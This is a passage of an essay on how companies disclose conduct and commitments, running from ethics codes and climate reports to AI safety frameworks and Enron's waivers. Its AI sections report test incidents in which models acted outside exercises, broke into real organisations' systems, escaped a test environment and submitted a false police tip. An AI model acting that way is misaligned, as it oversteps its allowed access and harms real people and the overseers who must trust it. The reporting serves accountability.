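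The later study reports that, in the three years after 2005, companies with a customised code were 25% more profitable than others of similar size in the same industry. The two groups probably differed in other ways that matching by size and industry did not remove, since a document addressed to a handful of officers is unlikely to have raised profits that much. The same differences could explain the restatements. A more convincing test would follow the companies that adopted a customised code between the two counts and see whether their restatements fell afterwards, but the number of companies with such a code rose by only ten.

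More recent research has moved from whether a code exists to how good it is. Duong, Fasan and Gotti, in *Living up to your codes?* (2022), surveyed the literature and found researchers still split between those who regard codes as window dressing and those who think they restrain managers. They suspected that the results conflicted because most studies had recorded only whether a company had a code. They instead used ratings of 337 large US companies from 2004 to 2012. The ratings covered the breadth of each code, supporting systems such as training and monitoring, and whether the company's practice on bribery and human rights matched the code. Companies with higher ratings had a lower cost of equity, meaning that investors accepted a lower return for holding their shares. The result held in several checks for reverse causation. But a low cost of equity shows that investors thought a company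 was less risky, not that its managers behaved better. And because the rating combines text with practice, the study cannot isolate the effect of a code's text.

The codes vary in quality. The Institute of Business Ethics' *Quality matters* reports that in 2023, 189 of Britain's 350 largest listed companies (54%) had a public code, and 108 companies (31%) had one that scored above 7 out of 10 on the institute's criteria.

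On balance, codes probably improve behaviour a little, but the studies give no good reason to think that a copied code does so without training or management interest behind it.

### A test for AI frameworks

AI safety frameworks share many headings. Developers may be working from a template, such as the Seoul commitments, the Frontier Model Forum's list of components, METR's comparison or now the California and EU rules. Or they may have reached similar conclusions because they face similar risks and read the same research. Plagiarism software could not show which explanation is right, because useful guidance can be shared word for word, as the financial sections of ethics codes show.

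A reader can instead apply a two-part test to any passage under a shared heading. The first part is to check the passage against a specific case. Suppose a model has reached the developer's threshold for biological weapons, its safeguards are unfinished and the launch is a week away. The passage should make clear what the developer must do and who decides. If it doesn't, the heading is part of a template, even if the developer adopted it sincerely.

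The second part is to replace the developer's name with a rival's and see whether anything becomes false. Developers that really agree on a practice should share the rule but differ in the details, because each must fit the rule to its own committees, models and release process. If a passage settles the case but would be equally true of any rival, the developer has accepted a common rule without showing that it has worked out how to apply it.

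Nearly every framework has a section on governance. Google's refers to "the appropriate governance function", a phrase that would suit any company and leaves a reader unable to tell who would decide about the launch. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is at least specific to OpenAI. Google ties its security levels to a precise outside scale, but it presents them as recommendations for the whole industry, and a reader still cannot tell what Google itself must do if its own security falls short in launch week.

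The test is better at detecting templates than at confirming agreement. A drafter who knows about it can easily add the name of a committee, and readers cannot tell from the text whether the committee ever meets. The test also assesses one passage at a time, unlike the exercises that score whole frameworks against a list of criteria.

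## Reporting the good news and leaving out the bad

A report can be specific throughout and still mislead, because the company chooses what to include. A mining company might give exact figures for the trees it planted and the hours of training it provided, but never mention a spill. Researchers use the term *selective disclosure* for reporting favourable or harmless facts while leaving out damaging ones.

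To notice that a company's report omits a spill, an outsider needs some independent idea of what the report should contain. Researchers have formed one either by collecting events from the news or by estimating how much damage each company does.

### Checking reports against the news

A *counter-account* is a record of a company's conduct that outsiders compile from sources the company does not control, such as newspapers, court cases and campaign groups. Boiral compiled one for 23 energy and mining companies whose reports for 2007 carried GRI's top grades, A or A+. He chose these industries because they cause serious environmental and social problems, attract press coverage and use GRI's guidelines fairly consistently. The work took nearly two years and went as follows:

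1. Boiral sorted the contents of the reports, about 2,700 pages, by GRI indicator. With 79 core indicators and 13 or 14 more for each industry, this produced over 2,100 spreadsheet entries.
2. Five researchers searched for damaging events from 2007 by combining each company's name with words such as "spill", "corruption" and "forced labour". They kept an event only if it was significant, fell under a GRI indicator and appeared in at least two independent sources. This left 116 events.
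3. For each event, Boiral looked up what the company had written under the relevant indicator. If he found nothing clear, he searched the report for the place, the type of problem and the people involved.
4. He then judged whether the company had described the event clearly, described it in an incomplete or distorted way, or left it out.

The companies described 10% of the events clearly and left out 54%. They covered the remaining 36% or so too vaguely for a reader to recognise the problem. Boiral's headline figure, that 90% of the events went unreported, includes both the omitted and the vaguely covered events, so it overstates how often the companies said nothing.

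BP's report was among the clearer ones, stating that the company had paid a $12 million fine in Alaska and was on probation. The German energy company RWE was vaguer. The European Commission was investigating whether it had illegally shut competitors out of a regional gas market, but RWE's report guaranteed fair access to its networks and mentioned only that the Commission wanted independent companies to run them. Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company, disclosed 86 spills that year, but its only photograph of a spill response showed a simulation. Across all 23 reports, Boiral found ten photographs that clearly showed pollution.

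Nineteen of the 23 reports had an A+, which meant an outside party had checked them. GRI's principles required reports to balance good and bad news, so Boiral concluded that the checks were less reliable than companies claimed. Another possibility is that the checkers compared the reports' figures, such as injury rates, with company records but never looked for events the companies had left out, such as lawsuits.

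The counter-account has its own weaknesses. It can include only events that reached the public, and a company may be even less likely to report events that nobody outside it noticed. Boiral also had hindsight, because he deliberately used articles and investigations published after 2007. Two of the official documents he cites against Shell date from 2008, when the company may already have finished its report.

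Some of the events were unproven allegations. Boiral counted them because GRI expected companies to respond to outside criticism even when they thought it unjustified. Deciding whether a response was adequate also takes judgement. The US Environmental Protection Agency had listed Teck Cominco's Red Dog Mine in Alaska as the country's top toxic polluter. The company replied in its report that 99.9% of the "releases" behind that ranking were piles of rock stored safely on the site. Boiral treats this as denial, but it might also be a fair point about how the agency counts. His stronger objection is that the report did not explicitly mention that nearby residents were preparing to sue over more than 770 alleged violations.

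Boiral studied no reports with lower grades, so we cannot tell from his results whether companies with an A were more or less candid than others.

### Measuring which figures are missing

Few researchers could repeat two years of work for every industry. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, a working paper by Marquis and Toffel, instead uses a measure that can be calculated from a commercial database. The published article, written with Zhou in 2016, covers 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007.

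The data came from Trucost, a firm that estimates the environmental impact of businesses. For each company, Trucost identified the relevant indicators, such as emissions of particular pollutants, and estimated the cost of the damage associated with each one. Marquis and Toffel measured selective disclosure as the share of relevant indicators for which the company published worldwide figures, minus the share of its total estimated damage that the disclosed indicators account for. The measure runs from −1 to 1.

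Suppose a mine causes $100 million of damage a year. Cyanide accounts for $50 million, greenhouse gases for $30 million, ammonia for $10 million, dust for $6 million and solvents for $4 million.

| What the mine discloses | Share of indicators | Share of damage | Selective disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia, dust and solvents | 3/5 = 0.60 | 20/100 = 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Cyanide and greenhouse gases | 2/5 = 0.40 | 80/100 = 0.80 | −0.40 |
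| All five | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first mine publishes more figures than the second but reveals much less. A mine that discloses nothing gets the same score as one that discloses everything, since neither misleads readers through its choice of figures, so the score does not measure openness. When Marquis and Toffel dropped the companies that disclosed nothing, their results barely changed.

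Marquis and Toffel found that companies with greater estimated environmental damage disclosed *less* selectively. Either result was plausible, because heavy polluters have more to hide but also more people watching them. A one-standard-deviation increase in damage was associated with a selective disclosure score about 0.10 lower, nearly half a standard deviation. The association was stronger in countries with more environmental campaign groups per head and in those with stronger civil liberties and political rights, although neither factor had a detectable effect across companies as a whole. Companies also listed abroad had an average score of −0.106, against −0.051 for the rest.

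Marquis and Toffel attribute this pattern to scrutiny and to international norms of openness. A company that expects campaigners to check its figures has reason to fear being caught. This is plausible, but greenhouse gases may explain part of the result. They account for most of the damage in energy-intensive industries such as steel and cement, so a steelmaker that publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions gets a strongly negative score. Many governments and investors were asking for that figure during the study period. Both averages above are below zero, which means that the typical company disclosed a larger share of its damage than of its indicators. Marquis and Toffel controlled for industry and for whether a country had ratified the Kyoto Protocol on emissions, which reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it.

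The damage estimates are also rough. Trucost calculated them from a company's sales in each industry and standard factors for that industry, so a steelmaker that had cleaned up its plants would get the same estimate as a dirtier rival with the same sales.

This finding and Boiral's can both hold because the two studies measured different things. Boiral found that energy and mining companies, which do a great deal of damage, were far from candid. But a mining company could publish every emissions total, score 0 on Marquis and Toffel's measure, and still leave out a cartel investigation. The companies Boiral studied left out more than half of his 116 events, even though the press had already covered all of them. Scrutiny seems to have more effect on standard figures, which outsiders expect every year and can compare across companies, than on one-off events.

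### What large companies acknowledge about AI

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for AI, but replaced damage costs with experts' judgements of which risks matter most. They studied the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and used a language model to mark passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. People then checked the classifications. The researchers also emailed the companies to invite corrections, and 16 replied.

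Of the 100 largest companies, 32% did not acknowledge any AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that the figure for the largest 1,000 is 62% (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). To count, a company only had to recognise that a risk existed or was relevant to it, not describe an incident or explain what it was doing about the risk. Of the top 100, 71 reported some safeguards, but they rarely linked them to particular risks.

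| AI risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% |
| Misalignment | 2% |
| Racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety | 0% |
| Concentration of power | 0% |

The risks companies acknowledged were not the ones experts considered most severe. In a companion survey of 272 specialists, dangerous capabilities, racing and concentration of power were among the five most severe risks. Across all the risks compared, the correlation between severity and acknowledgement was −0.16 (confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28), so the data are compatible with a weak relationship in either direction.

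Companies tended to acknowledge a risk more often if experts thought their industry was vulnerable to it, but not if experts held them responsible for addressing it. Saeri and colleagues interpret this as the familiar pattern of companies reporting risks to their own finances and neglecting risks to other people. The high figure for weapons and cyberattacks fits this pattern, because a bank that worries about criminals using AI against it counts as acknowledging that risk.

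Silence about these risks is weaker evidence of selective disclosure than silence about a spill. The events Boiral studied were specific and documented. Many of the AI risks are forecasts, and a company may honestly doubt them or consider them irrelevant to its business, as a supermarket might with misaligned models.

Most of the companies are also not frontier developers. Only 15 of the 200 develop general-purpose AI models, among them Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are missing because they were not listed on a stock exchange when the researchers drew the sample. The 13 general-purpose developers in the top 100 acknowledged an average of 8.1 of the 24 risks, compared with 2.9 for the top 100 as a whole. But while 11 of the 13 acknowledged discrimination, only two acknowledged misalignment, which they could hardly call irrelevant to their business.

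### Building a counter-account of an AI developer

Saeri and colleagues suggest that researchers could collect incident reports as independent evidence of what companies do. That would make it possible to apply Boiral's method to an AI developer. To check Anthropic's risk reports, for example, which the company publishes every three to six months, a researcher would:

1. note the period that a report covers and the risks that Anthropic's framework says it manages;
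2. collect incidents from that period from government testers, affected organisations, journalists and public databases, and keep those with at least two independent sources;
3. drop any incident that does not fall under one of the framework's risks;
4. establish when Anthropic learned of each remaining incident, to avoid Boiral's problem with hindsight;
5. search the risk report and record whether it describes each incident clearly, vaguely or not at all.

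One incident from the summer of 2026 would be an obvious candidate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI published its findings on 4 August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October. The researcher would have to decide whether a separate post counts as disclosure, or whether the incident must also appear in the risk report, where a reader wanting the whole picture would look.

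The second step would be much harder than it was for Boiral. People outside a company can see an oil spill and complain to a newspaper, but many AI incidents begin inside a company's own tests. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had itself announced those incidents on 30 July. The monitor and a newspaper article might look like two independent sources even though both depend on the company's announcement. A researcher who filled the list with incidents that the developer had already disclosed would give the developer a perfect score.

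A developer may also leave out an incident because it doesn't know about it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic began looking for such cases only after OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents, but it missed a set of runs that also had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed the gap in August while gathering records to share with METR. The missed runs included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

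Both searches followed outside pressure. Anthropic started the first because a rival had disclosed something, and it discovered the fourth incident while preparing records for an outside reader. This fits Marquis and Toffel's explanation, although the evidence covers a single company over a few months. It also suggests that the promise of an outside check can lead a company to learn more about itself before the check takes place.

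### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of the cases. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records. It had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators.

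Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after telling the police. The post describes four kinds of behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee. Anthropic attributed most of it to "persistence", meaning Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. It said the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved, and it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

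The police were less forgiving and complained that the company had not informed them for months, according to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026). They said in a statement that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and insisted that technology companies take all appropriate steps to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

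The companies Boiral studied left out events that were already in the newspapers. Anthropic, by contrast, deserves credit for publishing cases that the people affected had not noticed and might never have discovered. It also published them between its regular risk reports, so readers did not have to wait for the next one.

Even so, Anthropic controlled most of what readers could learn. It judged the severity of its own incidents, and in this case the impact was low more because of how tips on the police site were handled than because of any Anthropic safeguard. It also withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without that information outsiders cannot match the cases in the post to events reported elsewhere, which is the central step in a counter-account. They could identify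 the Philadelphia case because the police spoke about it publicly.

The 81-day delay is hard to judge without knowing when staff found the tip. If they found it in July and waited, Anthropic was slow to admit bad news. If they found it in October, Anthropic admitted it quickly but was slow to notice what its model had done, which calls for better monitoring. To let readers assess a delay, an incident report should therefore give the dates on which the incident happened, staff first learned of it, and staff told those affected.

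## Commitments too vague to check

A company's promise about the future is harder to test than an incident report, which outsiders can sometimes compare with other records because it describes the past. Outsiders can tell whether the company has kept its promise only if the wording rules something out.

### What makes a promise checkable

A commitment is checkable if a competent outsider who knew the facts could tell whether the company had kept it. It usually needs to specify an actor, an action, a trigger, a measure and a date. A developer's promise to improve its security as its models become more capable, for example, lacks a measure and a date.

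| Element | Vague version | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The company | The chief security officer |
| Action | Considers stronger security | Restricts access to the model's weights |
| Trigger | When models become highly capable | When a model scores 60% on a named hacking test |
| Measure | Adequate protection | No more than 50 accounts have access |
| Date | In due course | Within 30 days of the test |

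Under the vague version, the company could do nothing for years and still claim that the time to act had not come. Some promises need fewer elements. For instance, a ban needs no trigger, and a promise of a yearly audit already includes a date.

Whether a commitment can be checked also depends on its verb. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces commitments through successive versions of AI safety frameworks and ranks their wording from "must" down to "may". A developer that says it "may" withdraw a dangerous model keeps its word whether or not it withdraws the model. The paper also distinguishes lists that begin with "including" from lists that begin with "for example". A promise to test for serious risks "including cyber attacks" commits the developer to testing for cyber attacks, which a promise to test for serious risks, "for example cyber attacks", does not.

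Naming a real committee therefore doesn't make a passage checkable if the committee only "may consider" a pause.

### Cheap talk in climate reports

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to make and doesn't bind the speaker. In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) measured how much of companies' climate promises was cheap talk, using 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 by the roughly 1,500 companies in the MSCI World share index. They say they preferred annual reports to sustainability reports because annual reports are legally binding, which gives companies a stronger reason to be accurate.

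They worked as follows:

1. They took a small general-purpose language model and trained it further on about two million paragraphs of climate-related news, research abstracts and company reports. They call the result ClimateBERT.
2. They trained ClimateBERT to recognise climate commitments and to judge whether each one was specific, meaning numerical and quantifiable.
3. They ran it on the annual reports.
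4. For each company and year, they calculated the *cheap talk index*:

cheap talk index = commitments that are not specific ÷ all commitments

If 14 of a report's 20 climate commitments had no quantifiable target, the report would score 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70. A company that makes no commitments has no score, because the formula would divide by zero.

Bingler and colleagues rejected a simpler keyword list partly because the wording of climate texts varies a lot between sources. They also cite evidence that companies adjust their language when they expect software to read it.

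Between 2010 and 2020, climate commitments increased by nearly 20%, while cheap talk, the share of commitments that are vague, grew by almost 80% from its 2010 level. Suppose a company made 100 commitments in 2010 and 30 of them were vague. At the same growth rates, it would make 120 commitments in 2020, of which 54%, or about 65, would be vague. The number of specific commitments would fall from 70 to about 55. Among financial companies, commitments grew by more than 150% and cheap talk by more than 60%.

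The index measures only whether a promise is specific, not whether it is ambitious or checkable. A pledge to cut emissions by 1% by 2050 is specific but not ambitious. Anyone could check a pledge never to open another coal mine, even though it contains no number. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) applied similar classifiers to 828 US-listed companies and added a separate one for the ambition of targets.

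### Why the association is not a cause

Bingler and colleagues also tested whether three climate initiatives were associated with less cheap talk. The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) recommended what companies should disclose, and companies could publicly support its recommendations. Climate Action 100+ is a group of investors that presses selected companies directly. The Science Based Targets initiative checks companies' emissions targets. The researchers expected less cheap talk in all three cases but found it only among the companies that Climate Action 100+ had targeted.

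The differences were small. In Bingler and colleagues' regressions, TCFD supporters scored about 0.04 higher on the index than comparable companies, and companies targeted by Climate Action 100+ scored about 0.04 lower. Companies with a science-based target did not differ detectably from others. When the researchers used only the years from 2017 to 2020, the Climate Action 100+ result held up, but the TCFD result was weaker and no longer significant at the 5% level. It is therefore safer to say that TCFD supporters were no more specific than other companies than to say that they were clearly vaguer. *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (2022), by the same team, had concluded more harshly that companies' support for the TCFD was mostly cheap talk.

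Leippold, Bingler and colleagues became more careful about claiming causation. In their 2022 working paper, they wrote that engagement initiatives "effectively reduce" cheap talk. In the abstract of the published 2024 article, they wrote only that engagement "is associated with" less of it.

The later wording is right, because the regressions compared different companies in the same industry and year, rather than tracking whether a company's promises changed after investors got involved. Climate Action 100+ chose companies largely because they were among the world's biggest emitters. Regulators and campaigners already wanted figures from such companies, so their promises might have been more specific even without pressure from investors.

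Support for the TCFD has the opposite problem, because companies volunteered for it. A company that had just started thinking about climate change might both sign up and write in generalities. The TCFD also asked companies to describe their governance and strategy, which rarely involves numbers. A more convincing study would compare the companies the investors targeted with companies that narrowly missed the list, before and after the campaign began.

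The index may still be useful as a warning sign. From 2017 to 2020, companies with more cheap talk increased their total emissions faster, although there was no such link over the whole period from 2010. Companies with more bad environmental news also had more cheap talk, and more cheap talk in one year was followed by slightly more bad news in the next. An investor can use a correlation like this to decide which promises to believe without knowing its cause, but a government would need to know the cause before deciding whether to encourage investor engagement.

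### Twelve AI frameworks and 65 criteria

Researchers have assessed AI frameworks by reading them closely, which is feasible because there are so few. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026) is the most detailed assessment and covers the same twelve developers that METR counted. Stelling, Murray and colleagues did the work at SaferAI, which rates AI developers' risk management.

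Two researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and two others reviewed the scores. The criteria fall into four areas, each worth a quarter of the total. One criterion, for example, is whether the developer has stated the maximum risk it will accept in each domain. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the matter, 25% that it partly addresses it with sparse detail, 50% that it has a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% that it could hardly be better. Firm commitments score higher than discretionary ones.

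Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere was last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues then calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best existing practice on each of the 65 criteria. To see how this "peer ceiling" works, suppose one company scores 90% on audits and 0% on thresholds, and another scores 10% and 50%. Their averages are 45% and 30%, but a company that copied the better practice on each criterion would score 90% and 50%, an average of 70%.

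| Area | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% | 11 |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Governing the process | 20% | 75% | 55 |

The scores measure distance from an ideal that several of the same researchers helped write, so 34% isn't an official failing mark. The comparison between companies is more informative because it uses only practices that at least one company has already put in writing.

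### Where the wording gives way

Many of the low scores come from hedged wording, often where a firm promise would restrict the company most. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. xAI wrote in its framework that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". The company could leave the system running and still comply. Even so, Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50% for its policy on halting development, the same as OpenAI, which had committed to stop at its highest capability threshold. xAI's score seems generous, given their rule that discretionary wording earns less.

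Other clauses depend on competitors. Meta's highest threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so Meta's model might never reach it if a rival had a similar one. Under such clauses, each developer's standard falls when another's does, and an outsider cannot check whether a developer has met its standard without knowing what rival models can do.

A *risk tolerance* is the maximum risk that a company will accept, ideally stated as a probability of a given amount of harm. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. No developer had stated its risk tolerance in that form, and all scored below 25% on this group of criteria. Some had defined the harm. OpenAI counted the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as severe, and xAI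 used more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But neither said how likely such an event would have to be for the company to hold back a model. If OpenAI's staff estimated that a release carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing thousands of people, they could not tell from the definition whether to go ahead.

Missing numbers also weaken the rules that link a danger to a safeguard. Eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They often used terms such as "meaningful uplift" (significant help to an attacker) without defining "meaningful". None set a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also found that frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear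 power.

Even a precise rule needs someone to check that staff follow it. In many industries, internal auditors do this. They are employees who check the risk managers' work but do not report to them. Seven of the twelve developers, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, for stating that its framework was subject to independent internal audit. It did not make clear whether the auditors would examine the risks or only the paperwork.

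### Limits of the scores, and newer ones

The most serious limitation, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, is that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A developer could earn a high mark for a clear capability threshold even if the threshold was so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. It could also score well for promising an audit, then hire an incompetent auditor. The scores are therefore better evidence of whether outsiders could hold a developer to its framework than of whether the framework would keep anyone safe.

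They also assessed documents rather than conduct, so a careful company that writes little down would score worse than a careless one with a good drafter. Conduct can differ from what a company has committed to. For instance, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

Small differences between companies' scores mean little, because the scores depend on judgement and the paper has some internal inconsistencies. For example, G42's governance score is 38% in one place and 42% in another. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but it is still a reason to give G42's rank little weight.

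The scores are also getting old. They cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic has since rewritten. The closest thing to an update is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It used evidence up to 3 June to grade nine companies on six subjects, including safety frameworks. For their frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D.

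These grades cannot show whether the wording has improved, because the method was different. A panel of seven experts graded each company, weighing the evidence as they saw fit, and gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D− although neither had published a framework. But the panel read newer documents and had much the same complaint. According to the Future of Life Institute, thresholds are still "rarely quantitative", so outsiders can't tell what evidence would make a developer strengthen its safeguards.

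### Six clauses, as an illustration

The cheap talk index is simple enough to apply by hand to AI frameworks. A clause counts as specific if it contains a number, a fixed interval or another measurable quantity. The two Anthropic clauses below come from its policy of July 2026, and the Google clause comes from its framework of April 2026. The other three come from the versions that Stelling and colleagues scored.

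| Developer | Clause, shortened | Specific? |
|---|---|---|
| Naver | Evaluate models every three months, or when performance increases sixfold | Yes |
| G42 | Have an external audit of compliance every year | Yes |
| Anthropic | Treat a threshold as met if models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five | Yes |
| Anthropic | Maintain or improve on its current protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons | No |
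| Google | Deploy only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable | No |
| xAI | "May" shut down a system temporarily if risks are "material and unjustifiable" | No |

Three of the six clauses are not specific, so the index is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50. This figure is only an illustration, because the clauses are hand-picked to show different kinds of wording, and a single Anthropic policy contains about 60 commitments by Zhu's count. One verdict is also debatable, because Anthropic added that its filters would be at least as robust as its first-generation filters, which someone with access to both could test. If that counts as specific, the index falls to 0.33.

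The index also gives the three specific clauses the same credit, although some are easier to check than others. An outsider can ask G42 each year who carried out the audit. Naver runs its tests internally, so an outsider would have to rely on Naver to report them. Anthropic's clause contains a clear number, but the threshold is met only "if we determine" that it is, and hardly anyone outside the company could estimate what it would cost to replace its researchers.

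### The case for flexible wording

A developer may have good reason to word a commitment vaguely, because a precise threshold can turn out to be wrong. Suppose a developer promised in 2024 to halt when a model scored 80% on a particular biology test. Two years later, harmless models might reach 80% because the questions had leaked into their training data. Or a dangerous model might score lower because the test measured textbook knowledge and the real obstacle was laboratory skill. The developer would then have to follow a rule that no longer made sense or break a public promise, perhaps with legal consequences.

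Anthropic says in its current policy that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. Instead, it recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, and it hopes to make its recommendations more specific over time. It also admits that one developer's idea of a good argument may differ greatly from another's.

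A second argument for vague commitments concerns competition. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a developer that stopped alone might fall behind less careful ones. This is a reason to make a promise conditional, but not to make it vague. A conditional promise, such as "We will halt if these three rivals halt," can still be checked.

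Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit a framework meant to help a company learn how to manage new risks, but it is less suitable for one that regulators and the public are supposed to enforce. They think current frameworks are better suited to learning, even though new laws increasingly treat them as commitments to be enforced.

Comparing developers with their peers can test how much of the vagueness unsettled science explains. If the science is the obstacle, wording should be vaguest where the science is weakest, and no developer should have done much better there. Risk analysis fits this well, since even a framework combining developers' best practices would score only 28%. The pattern also appears within the treatment of risks, where the same combined framework would score 74% on security measures, which developers can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity, but 40%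 on safeguards against misuse. Meta's April 2026 framework is similar. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta uses scores on hacking challenges to set its cyber risk level, but discloses no performance thresholds for chemical and biological risks, where it calls for more research.

The median governance score is 20% against a ceiling of 75%, even though developers need no scientific breakthrough to name the person who can stop a launch, set up a board committee or appoint an internal auditor. Banks have done such things for decades. A company with the median score in all four areas would get 18.5% overall. If it adopted its peers' best governance practices and changed nothing else, it would reach about 32%, close to Anthropic's score. Doing the same for risk analysis would add less than three points.

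The scientific defence is also weaker than it looks for the automation of AI research, one of the least understood risks. Anthropic partly defines its threshold as double the expected rate of progress, and explains the arithmetic. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency would each normally triple in a year, combined progress is ninefold, so two years' progress in one year would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold. OpenAI's threshold, in the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, was a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google refers only to progress "substantially" faster than historical rates. Anthropic's and OpenAI's numbers may turn out to be wrong, but outsiders can at least dispute them.

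The peer ceiling has its own weakness, because on 24 of the 65 criteria the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as the frontier developers. A company far from building a dangerous model can promise a lot, since it doesn't expect to have to deliver. So the ceiling shows that a company can write a firm commitment, but not that a leading developer could keep it under pressure. This doesn't excuse the vague governance sections, though, because some of the best governance practices come from leading developers. OpenAI scored 90% for both its advisory group and its board oversight, and Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for its policy.

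Developers can also be flexible without being evasive. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments", and promises to grade its own progress against them. Readers can see how firmly Anthropic is committed, which is unclear when a clause sounds binding but contains the word "may". A developer that can't yet say which test would show that a model is too dangerous can still name the people who will choose the test and the date by which they will publish it.

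## Waivers and revisions that readers are not told about

Even a precise commitment does little to constrain a company that can set it aside without telling anyone. It can do so for one person or occasion by granting a waiver, or permanently by revising the text. Either way, the document on its website looks much the same as before.

### Enron's three waivers

Enron's code barred employees from profiting personally from a company that did business with Enron. The chief executive could allow an exception if he found it would not harm Enron's interests. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, needed an exception because he wanted to run private investment funds that would trade mainly with Enron, which would put him on both sides of those deals.

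A U.S. Senate subcommittee reported in 2002 that Enron's chief executive, Kenneth Lay, approved a waiver of the company's code of conduct so that its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, could run funds that did business with Enron. Lay asked the board to ratify his decision, although Enron's rules did not require him to. The directors first considered it in June 1999, in a one-hour telephone meeting that also covered a stock split and a new corporate jet. By October 2000 they had approved two more waivers. An accountant at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had privately described the idea as "conflicts galore". The funds made hundreds of millions of dollars at Enron's expense, and because of the waivers Enron did not have to change its code.

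### One waiver in five years

Congress responded with Section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires companies to disclose waivers as well as whether they have a code. Under the SEC's rules, a company that grants a waiver to its chief executive or a senior finance officer must publish the person's name, the date and the nature of the waiver within five business days. The SEC defines a waiver as the company's approval of a "material departure" from the code. The rules also cover implicit waivers, in which an executive officer learns of a departure and the company fails to act within a reasonable time.

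The SEC estimated that each company would report a waiver or a change to its code about once every three years. At that rate, the 200 randomly chosen companies that Rodrigues and Stegemoller examined over five years for *Placebo Ethics* would have made more than 300 reports. They found only one waiver, which is very few even if many of the expected reports were changes to codes. All public companies together filed only 36 waivers with the SEC in the six years after the Act. Share prices generally did not react, so Rodrigues and Stegemoller suspected that companies were disclosing only harmless waivers.

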